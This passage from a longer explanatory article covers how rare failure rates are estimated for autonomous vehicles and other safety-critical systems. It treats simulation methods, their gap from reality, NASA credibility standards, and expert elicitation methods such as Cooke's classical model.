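The researchers tested real cars among computer-simulated ones on an urban track in Ann Arbor and a highway track in Ypsilanti, Michigan. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the university's own account, the method can reduce test miles by 99.99%, and time and cost by a factor of a thousand. If the same reduction in miles held for fatal crashes, RAND's 275 million miles would shrink to 27,500, which a single car could drive in a few months. However, the reduction depends on how well the sampler suits the tested car. In the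 overtaking experiment by Yang and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Nature paper, it was a factor of 27 to 46.

### What recent work has added

The same Michigan group has since moved from single roads to complete trips through a simulated town with traffic lights and roundabouts. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the surrounding simulated drivers occasionally make the human mistake of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a car running a red light. The researchers adjust how often drivers make these mistakes until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

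At each critical moment, the program picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous moves more probable. All the others behave naturally. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios $P/q$ at every moment, so even small changes multiply. If each of 200 moments contributed a ratio of 1.1, the run's weight would be 190 million, and a single run could dominate the whole estimate. Leaving most of the traffic unchanged limits the weights by keeping most of the ratios at exactly 1.

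Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this method on Autoware.Universe, a free driving program popular with researchers. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) had estimated 4.16 per 1,000 miles for the same program, or about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio fell by about half mostly because the human benchmark rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles, while the program's estimated crash rate fell by 28%.

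With a crash rate this high, importance sampling was hardly necessary. Plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, enough to estimate the rate to within 10%. A car as safe as a human driver would need 33 million miles, and the Autoware result doesn't show how well importance sampling performs at such low crash rates. The trips did reveal that the program failed to get through certain roundabouts and stopped unexpectedly, a problem its developers fixed after the researchers reported it.

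The method may also simulate too few of the situations that a person would handle easily and a machine would not, because it judges which moves are dangerous using a model of a human driver in place of the tested car. In the TeraSim test, the program received the exact position of everything around it, so the crash rate couldn't include crashes caused by a failure to see a pedestrian.

### Finding failures without measuring them

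Many simulation studies search for situations in which the system fails, so that engineers can fix the failures, rather than estimate a failure rate. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 papers on such methods from a four-year period. The overview in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes newer methods, including generative models that steer realistic traffic towards a crash and language models that write the paths of the colliding vehicles.

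Adaptive stress testing is a search weighted towards plausible failures. A reinforcement-learning program disturbs the system step by step, for instance by adding errors to its sensor readings. The program receives more reward for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones, and a penalty if the run ends without a collision. The penalty is larger the further apart the vehicles stayed, so even runs without a collision help guide the search towards one.

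Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the program adds errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position.

| Method | Runs | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random sensor errors | 2,000 | 0% |
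| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

The last method, which resembles the cross-entropy method, repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its runs. It found fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but the collisions it found were more varied and came from much more likely sensor errors. Warner and colleagues warn that the failures adaptive stress testing finds can all follow a single pattern.

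The 94.6% measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck would have one. Only the row with no collisions supports a claim about frequency. The sensor errors in that row were random, so the $3/r$ rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.15% of such cut-ins end in a collision, provided real sensor errors are no worse than the simulated ones.

A search that finds no failures doesn't support any such bound, because it may have missed failures that exist. While choosing settings for adaptive stress testing, Warner and colleagues changed only the learning rate, from 0.0003 to 0.001. The share of runs with a collision fell from 96% to 3%, with the same truck in the same situation. A developer who had tried only the higher rate might have concluded that the truck was hard to crash.

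### Near collisions in the air

ACAS X is a family of systems, developed for the FAA, that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Two aircraft are so rarely on a collision course that simulating whole flights would waste almost all the computing time. The developers therefore simulated only encounters. They used recorded radar tracks to build statistical models of how aircraft move, drew large numbers of encounters from these models, and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

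They ran each encounter with and without the system. Suppose 1,000 encounters end in a near collision without the system. With it, 50 of these still do, and so do 10 others that would have passed safely without its advice to the pilots. The risk ratio is then 60/1,000, or 6%. Running every encounter twice identifies the 10 near collisions that the system caused, which could not be identified by comparing accident records from before and after its introduction. Errors in the assumed frequency of encounters affect both counts, so they distort the ratio less than they would an absolute rate. To get a rate per flight hour, an assessor still has to multiply by the frequency of encounters.

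Researchers developed adaptive stress testing to find near collisions that remained with ACAS X in operation. Simulations of random encounters measured how often the system failed, while adaptive stress testing provided examples of how it failed. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* notes that importance sampling has also been used in aircraft collision avoidance.

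### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo took the situations it simulated from real crashes, not from a statistical model. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, began with every fatal crash from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a driverless taxi service. They reconstructed 72 of these crashes that involved a passenger vehicle and for which they had a map. They then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations.

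| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In the three crashes that did not change, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind. Many of the conflicts in the first row began with a driver breaking the law, which makes the perfect score there less surprising. In an example from Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the human driver was speeding and ran a red light, and the software avoided the crash by doing neither. The second row is a harder test, but even there, the results for Waymo's attentive-driver model suggest that any driver who was paying attention would provide much of the benefit.

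Scanlon and colleagues caution that they simulated each crash only once and relied on police reports for the details, so small changes in speed or timing might alter some of the results. The sample is also small. Even if the 52 crashes were a random sample of all such conflicts, 52 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.6%.

A larger problem is that the sample contains only crashes that human drivers failed to avoid. The human score is therefore zero by definition, and software that was better in these situations but worse in all others would still look excellent. The study doesn't count the conflicts that people in Chandler resolved safely over those ten years, and Waymo's software might have failed in some of them. It also can't include accidents that only a driverless car would have, such as the dragging in the Cruise collision.

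## When can a simulation be believed?

All of these estimates assume that a system that crashes or passes in simulation would do the same in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the difference between simulated and real driving or try to reduce it. When a simulator is easier than reality, the car passes tests that it would fail on the road, and the false confidence this gives engineers can lead to deaths. A simulator can also raise false alarms, so that engineers waste time and money on faults the car doesn't have.

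### Where the errors come from

The simulated vehicle may not move like the real one. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco sent the same steering commands to a small robot car and to a computer model of it. The model's turning radius averaged about 0.98 metres in each direction. The real car's averaged 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The researchers suspect that the model's tuning had relied on right turns.

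Sensor signals are harder to imitate. Rain weakens the light that returns to a laser sensor, so a simulator that leaves out this effect may show the software a pedestrian whom the real sensor would miss.

Simulations can also be wrong about how other people behave. Suppose engineers replay a recording of real traffic, and the shuttle brakes earlier than the car that made the recording. The recorded driver behind can't react and runs into the shuttle, producing a false alarm. If the engineers instead program simulated drivers who always brake in time, the shuttle will seem safer than it is.

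Finally, the simulator needs accurate figures for how often each situation occurs. If 3% of mornings are foggy and the simulator is set to 1%, the estimated number of crashes in fog will be a third of the true number. This error only changes the size of a risk that the simulation already includes, whereas an error in the sensor model can remove a risk completely.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

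Engineers check a simulation in three ways, which a calculation of the shuttle's stopping distance can illustrate. A vehicle that brakes from speed $v$ with a constant deceleration $a$ stops in a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the shuttle brakes from 20 miles an hour (8.94 metres per second) at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in 8.0 metres, ignoring any delay before it brakes.

Verification means checking that the program computes its model correctly. A simulator moves the shuttle forward in short time steps. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the program keeps the speed constant within a step, it will calculate a stopping distance of about 8.4 metres. Steps of 0.01 seconds give 8.04 metres. Engineers can find this error without testing a real vehicle.

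Validation checks that a model matches the world closely enough for its intended use. It helps to compare more than the final result. In braking trials with the robot car, the simulated car approached at 0.29 metres per second and stopped in 16 centimetres, while the real one approached at 0.43 metres per second and stopped in 18. With equally good brakes, the slower simulated car should have needed only about 8 centimetres. The results varied considerably between trials, but it seems that the simulated brakes were too weak and the lower speed largely offset this, making the stopping distances similar.

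Uncertainty quantification means working out how errors in the inputs affect the answer. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 9 metres ahead of the shuttle. At the assumed deceleration, the shuttle stops with a metre to spare. But if the engineers know only that the deceleration is between 4 and 6 metres per second squared, with every value equally likely, the stopping distance is between 6.7 and 10 metres, with a 22% chance of exceeding 9.

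The meaning of the 22% depends on why the deceleration is uncertain. If the deceleration varies from one stop to the next, the shuttle will hit 22% of the pedestrians who step out at this distance. If it is a fixed value that nobody has measured, there is a 22% chance that the shuttle will hit all of them. Simulating a million more stops would not show which is true, but an afternoon of brake tests would.

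### Ordinary data and extreme claims

Most validation data come from ordinary conditions, but claims about rare catastrophic failures concern extreme ones. The shuttle's engineers can compare real and simulated braking thousands of times on dry tarmac, but they may have no measurements for worn tyres on black ice. A good match on dry tarmac does not guarantee a good match on ice. Similarly, the robot car's model was fairly accurate for right turns but badly wrong for left turns.

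Extreme conditions can also occur together, and the model may be wrong only for some combinations. With ten conditions, such as rain, darkness and a full load, engineers could test both extremes of each one in 20 trials, but testing every combination of those extremes would take 1,024.

Suppose a simulator predicts one crash per 100 million miles and models every cause it includes correctly. It omits one cause, perhaps wet snow blocking a sensor, that leads to a crash once every 20 million miles. This adds five crashes per 100 million miles, so the true total is six.

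| Simulated miles | Simulated crashes | Estimate per 100 million miles, with 95% interval | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 1 (0.8 to 1.2) | 6 |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 1 (0.98 to 1.02) | 6 |
| 100 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1 (0.998 to 1.002) | 6 |

More runs only narrow the interval around the wrong answer, as with the low-sun failures. Choosing the runs better would have revealed those failures, but even importance sampling can't find a failure that the simulator can't produce.

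Real driving could reveal the omission. At the true rate, a fleet has a 97% chance of at least one crash in 60 million miles. If the simulator were right, the chance would be 45%. Driving that distance without a crash would therefore be good evidence against an omission this large, although a single crash would prove little. To confirm the simulator's figure, the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash.

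### The same tests, real and simulated

In the robot-car study, the researchers also compared complete drives by running the car round indoor tracks with obstacles and repeating the same tests in simulation. They tested both a neural network that steered directly from camera images and a system that located obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

They also tried two mixtures of real and simulated testing. In the first, the real car drove but its software received only simulated sensor data. In the second, known as mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

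| Test | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Path planner, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Path planner, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
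| Path planner, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The real and simulated cars failed in a similar number of runs, 7 and 5 out of 29 respectively, but never in the same test. The simulation predicted failures for the camera network on the hard course that did not happen with the real car, and it predicted none in the two tests that the real car failed.

The samples are small. If the path planner failed equally often on the real course and in simulation, a split of four failures to none in this direction would occur about 4% of the time. On the same assumption, the camera network's split of five to none would occur 0.4% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

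The mixtures help explain the disagreements. On the hard course, the camera network, which the researchers had trained on real images, failed whenever it received simulated images, even in the real car. The simulated images therefore caused the failures, not the simulated car's movement. In a further test, the researchers gave the path planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so its four earlier failures had come from errors in perception. The simulation missed these failures because its sensor data were too clean.

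Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every test. But it needs a real car in a real place and runs no faster than ordinary driving, so it can't supply millions of runs. The study is also weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a full-size car, since the hard course was only four metres across.

Waymo checked its simulator against track tests with full-size cars and required it to produce at least as many collisions as the tests did. This protects against a simulator that is too easy overall. On its own, the rule could miss the pattern in the robot-car study, because false alarms in some cases can offset missed collisions in others.

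Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Only 34 reported a safety outcome such as collisions. Many more compared sensor data or the paths vehicles took, and differences in these may or may not change whether a car passes a test. The reviewers want researchers to publish paired real and simulated runs, and to count false confidence and false alarms separately.

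### What a credibility assessment requires

A credibility assessment examines whether a simulation is accurate enough to support the claim based on it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) has 43 requirements for this purpose. The agency first wrote the standard in response to a review after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. A project must record what the simulation is for, how much a decision depends on it, and how closely it must match reality. The project then grades the simulation from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Validation is the most relevant factor here, and the others include the origin of the data, the treatment of uncertainty and the independence of the reviewers.

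| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | The concept behind the model is sound and suits the problem |
| 2 | Some important results match measurements from a similar system |
| 3 | All important results match the real system in a representative environment, over much of its operating range |
| 4 | All results match the real system in its actual environment, over its whole operating range |

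Track trials with the real shuttle might be enough for level 3. Level 4 would require measurements across the whole operating range, including the most extreme conditions. A developer who had those measurements would hardly need the simulation, so claims about rare catastrophic failures will usually rest on a lower level. At level 2 and above, a more detailed simulation that has reached the same level can replace real measurements, but the evidence then depends on how accurate that simulation is.

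NASA sets no minimum level. Each project chooses its own and must tell decision-makers about any shortfall. If analysts use a simulation outside the conditions in which it was validated, they must attach a warning in which they state how far outside they went and assess the consequences. The warning is useful, but the assessment has to rely on judgement because nobody has compared the simulation with reality in the new conditions.

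The standard's minimum condition for a good match is only that the uncertainty ranges around the simulated and real averages overlap, which is lenient. For the path planner on the hard course, the 95% interval is 16% to 84% for the real failure rate and 0% to 37% for the simulated rate. These overlap, so a simulation that missed every failure would meet the condition, but only because there were so few runs. A project needs a stricter criterion of its own, such as a limit on how many real failures the simulation may miss.

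The new UN rules for automated driving also require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). UN testing guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the situations compared, according to a review by Lambertenghi and colleagues. The UN had already included principles for assessing simulations in its regulation on driver-assistance systems, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

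Some practical details are still undecided. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a document that will explain the new rules to manufacturers, including those on simulation credibility. Participants at a May 2026 workshop discussed extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), they still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills that auditors need.

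An assessment can also approve a simulation for a narrow purpose. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, combines virtual tests with physical checks but allows the virtual tests to assume perfect perception. That assumption is reasonable for testing how a car brakes and steers around something it has detected, but it leaves out perception errors, the kind that made the robot car hit real obstacles.

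### Simulators that learn from data

Engineers used to build simulated streets and sensor models largely by hand, or reconstruct them from recordings. Newer simulators learn from examples to generate the sensor data. Waymo (2026) announced one in February, the Waymo World Model, which produces camera and laser data. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. One demonstration starts with a recording of a real encounter with a vehicle driving the wrong way, then continues with generated images, so the events can differ from those recorded.

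The main attraction of Genie 3 is variety. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics (2026) that traditional simulators are limited by the road data developers collect. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos, so Waymo can use it to create situations its cars have never encountered. This could help developers find hazards missing from their lists, but it doesn't show how often those hazards occur.

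Accuracy is harder to judge. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo's announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Realistic images are not enough to show that a simulator is accurate, because a neural network can respond differently to real and generated images that look the same to a person. A simulator that reproduces recordings well can also be inaccurate once the car leaves the recorded path.

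A more serious problem arises if the simulator and the driving software learned from the same data. Suppose almost everyone in a fleet's recordings is standing or walking. The driving software may fail to recognise a person lying in the road. A simulator trained on the same recordings may draw that person badly, or put an upright figure there instead. The software then passes the test despite this fault.

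A simulator can hide many more faults if its errors coincide with those of the driving software. Suppose the software mishandles 5% of unusual situations, and the simulator misrepresents 5% of them in a way that would hide a fault. If the two kinds of error are independent, faults stay hidden in 0.25% of unusual situations. If both occur wherever their shared recordings are sparse, the figure could reach 5%, twenty times as high. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about systems that vote on the outputs of separately written programs.

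Genie 3's outside videos are therefore an advantage, because they reduce the overlap between the two sets of data. They help less with the laser sensor, because ordinary videos contain no laser measurements. The generated laser data must therefore depend on other recordings, presumably Waymo's own. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend that developers test such simulators on data not used to train either the simulator or the driving software. A revised NASA handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the agency's standard to AI models.

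### The developers' case

Developers have good reasons to use simulation despite these doubts. They can repeat a dangerous situation exactly, change one detail, and rerun the whole set of situations after every software update, none of which is possible on public roads. Many uses don't require an accurate crash rate. If a simulation reveals a fault, engineers can check it on a track, so a false alarm may waste only an afternoon. When they compare two versions of the software, some of the simulator's errors cancel out, as in the paired ACAS X encounters.

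Simulation can also make physical trials more informative. The review describes a method called Sim2Val that does this with control variates, a standard statistical technique. Suppose engineers run $n$ track trials, simulate the same trials, and then simulate a much larger number $N$ from the same mix of situations. They estimate the average real result as

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}_n + \beta\,(\bar{x}_N - \bar{x}_n)$$

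Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the average real result on the track, $\bar{x}_n$ is the average simulated result for those trials, and $\bar{x}_N$ is the average simulated result over the larger set. The term in brackets corrects for track trials that happened to be easier or harder than usual, and $\beta$ sets the size of the correction. If the simulator is always wrong by the same amount, the error cancels.

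The best choice of $\beta$ reduces the variance of the estimate to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At a correlation of 0.9, 100 track trials combined with simulation give as precise an estimate as about 526 track trials alone. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 133. In the robot-car study, the correlation between real and simulated failures was −0.26, so 100 trials would have been equivalent to only 107.

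Measuring the correlation between simulated and real results works well for quantities that every trial provides, such as stopping distance. But if none of 100 track trials ends in a crash, engineers can't measure the correlation for crashes, and someone has to judge how far to trust the simulator on them.

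## How well do experts judge the chance of rare failures?

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, compares estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew on a single flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and NASA management at roughly 1 in 100,000.

The shuttle flew 135 missions before it retired in 2011 and had two fatal accidents, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*. That is one loss in about 68 flights. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100 on every flight, as the engineers estimated, the probability of two or more losses would have been 39%. With management's figure, it would have been about one in a million. The 95% interval for the average risk per flight runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in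 19, so the record rules out management's figure but does not confirm the engineers'.

The engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk at earlier dates using NASA's risk model, which by then incorporated 30 years of flights. The risk for the first flight came out at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). Hamlin found little improvement before Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. The flight record can't settle whether 1 in 12 or 1 in 100 was closer, because a first loss on the 25th flight has a probability of 1.0% at the higher risk and 0.8% at the lower.

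Management had little evidence for its figure. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying that "Statistics don't count for anything". The safety officer at the launch range used the record of earlier rockets, in which 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. After allowing for early design errors and NASA's special care, he concluded that each of the shuttle's two solid rockets might achieve a failure rate slightly below 1 in 100, but probably not 1 in 1,000.

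Engineers also disagreed about the risk. For the shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per mission, those at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman made his own estimate from the test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half. He guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission takes about 500 seconds, so he put the chance at 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting known problems that had not been fixed. His guess could be wrong, but readers can see where he used it and substitute their own.

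### Cooke's classical model

In structured elicitation, an analyst asks every expert the same precise questions and records the answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke added a test of the experts. In his classical model, the analyst mixes in calibration questions, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% value. Each percentage is the chance, in the expert's judgement, that the true value lies below the one given.

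These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth with probabilities $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. After $N$ calibration questions, the analyst works out the shares $s = (s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$ of true answers that fell into each interval. The mismatch between $s$ and $p$ is

$$I(s \mid p) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln \frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

If the expert's probabilities are right, $2N\,I(s \mid p)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. A score near 0 means that the expert's probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

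Suppose two engineers, Ann and Ben, each answer ten calibration questions about the driverless shuttle.

| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | $2N\,I$ | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |

The true value fell within Ann's 90% range nine times out of ten, but within Ben's only six times. If Ben's range had contained it only four times, with three true values above his range and three below, his score would have been 0.002.

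An expert could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If $r_k$ is the share of this range taken up by the expert's interval $k$, the information score for the question is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

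One question might be how far away the shuttle's camera first detects a pedestrian in fog. Ann answers 10, 14 and 22 metres, Ben answers 24, 26 and 30, and the distance in the test log is 18 metres. The full range is then 8 to 32 metres. Ann scores 0.45 for information and Ben scores 1.05, even though Ben was wrong, because this score does not depend on the true answer. The analyst averages each expert's information score over all the questions.

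An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w = \text{calibration} \times \text{information} \quad \text{if calibration} \ge \alpha$$

If 0.45 and 1.05 are also the averages, Ann's weight is 0.68 × 0.45 = 0.31 and Ben's is 0.10 × 1.05 = 0.11. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 74% and 26%. If Ann puts the chance that the shuttle's failure rate exceeds its target at 1% and Ben puts it at 10%, the weighted answer is 3.3%, compared with 5.5% with equal weights.

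The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best product of scores on the calibration questions. This often leaves only one expert with any weight. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* explains that the cut-off also has a theoretical purpose, which is to ensure that experts maximise their long-run score only by stating what they really believe.

### Procedures that rely on discussion

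Other procedures rely more on experts learning from each other. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity stops a senior or forceful person from dominating, but it also prevents the experts from debating directly.

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first write down private judgements, then discuss them with a facilitator, and finally agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after listening to the whole discussion. IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also begins with private estimates and a discussion, but each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates.

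| Procedure | Do experts confer? | How do many answers become one? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Not necessarily, and each answers alone | Average weighted by scores on calibration questions |
| Delphi | Only through anonymous rounds | Average or median of the last round |
| SHELF | Yes, with a facilitator | The group agrees on a distribution |
| IDEA | Yes, between two private rounds | Average of the second estimates, sometimes weighted by score |

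Discussion can correct a misread question or reveal a test result that only one expert knew about. It can also make the experts' errors more alike, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. SHELF has no built-in check for this because the group's answer depends on the quality of the discussion, but an analyst can still ask the group a few calibration questions.

The way experts' estimates are averaged also affects the result. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead spreads the result over both ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a study in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive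 for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, and the true number was 200. When the researchers averaged the full distributions and took the median of the result, they got close to 200, even with equal weights.

### Does weighting by score work?

Most experts do badly on calibration questions. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* reports that only 140 of 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006 had a calibration score above 0.05. In the 33 studies examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), the best expert on a panel typically had a calibration score 890,000 times the worst's.

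Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when both were scored on the questions used to set the weights. This is a weak test because the weights had been fitted to those answers. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and scored both methods on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting had the higher product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting scored higher in 42.

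On the held-out questions, performance weighting scored 7.5 times as high as equal weighting in a study of flight crew errors, less than half as high in a study of surgical procedures, and the same in a study of air traffic controller errors.

The advantage of performance weights comes entirely from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Because the combined score multiplies calibration by information, doubling the information fully offsets halving the calibration score. This may suit a government department that needs a usable forecast. In a safety case, a range that is too narrow and misses a high failure rate could lead to deaths, while one that is too wide usually leads to more testing, so an assessor has reason to look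 at the calibration score separately.

Critics have obtained results less favourable to performance weighting. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the experts' weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage when they applied the same test to 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they later applied it to 40.

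Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, two experts put the chance of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and a coin lands heads and tails equally often. Weighting the experts by how well they predicted the tosses gives them equal weight and a combined estimate of 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined estimate for tails falls to 0.32, and the analyst then tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the combination looks bad whichever toss is removed.

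The bias is real, although two experts with exactly opposite errors make it look larger than it would usually be. It should also affect Colson and Cooke's own test somewhat, since removing any questions tilts the remaining ones the other way, but performance weighting still did better there. Lin and Cheng's scores differ considerably from those of the standard software, and nobody has settled in print why. A remaining concern is that Cooke, who devised the method, co-wrote both favourable reviews, which judge it by the same product of scores that sets the weights. Using a different measure, Eggstaff and colleagues found in a large study that the performance-weighted middle value was closer to the truth in 74% of predictions.

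Cooke and colleagues tested whether good scores might be luck by shuffling each panel's answers at random among its members, 1,000 times per study. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Skill therefore carries over from one calibration question to another, at least in most panels. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

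### Severe accidents at nuclear power plants

Nuclear regulators turned to expert elicitation because they needed estimates for events that rarely happen. NUREG-1150, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1990, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American plants. Computer models and test data could not settle some of the most important questions, such as how far the pressure in the containment building would rise if molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel, and how much pressure the building could withstand.

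The Commission had issued a first draft in 1987, and reviewers criticised its informal use of judgement. For the final version, analysts recruited panels of specialists for the main groups of questions and trained them to express uncertainty as probabilities. The panels met to agree on what each question meant and to hear the available evidence. The experts then had time to do their own calculations and met again to discuss them. Each expert gave probabilities in a separate interview and had to explain the reasoning in writing. The analysts averaged the answers with equal weights and ran the risk model many times, drawing values for the uncertain quantities from the resulting distributions.

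The questions broke a rare accident down into steps. A panel could judge whether the containment would fail if the fuel had melted through the vessel at high pressure, instead of guessing the yearly chance of a large release of radioactive material. Physics and small experiments can inform the narrower question. The model then multiplied the probabilities of the steps together. This approach makes each judgement easier, but errors can build up. If experts underestimate each of four probabilities by a factor of three, the product is too low by a factor of 81.

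Giving the experts equal weight avoided an argument about who the best ones were, but it meant that nobody measured their skill. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half a panel is sure the containment will hold and the other half is sure it will fail, the average probability of failure is 50%, which no one on the panel believes. The experts' written reasons are valuable here because later researchers can use them to find out which half was right.

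A later European and American study did score experts, on 23 questions about how material disperses in the atmosphere. This subject is easier to score because researchers can release a harmless tracer and measure where it goes. Colson and Cooke use the study to illustrate that, even with 23 questions, an expert's weight could change a lot when the analyst removed just one.

### From common quantities to rare ones

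Calibration questions need known answers, so they mostly concern things that happen often enough to measure. An expert may judge braking distances or the number of contaminated beef samples well and still be unable to estimate how often a fleet will kill someone. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the questions of interest if the differences in performance were specific to the calibration questions. Their shuffling test makes it unlikely that the differences are due to luck, but it compares calibration questions only with each other.

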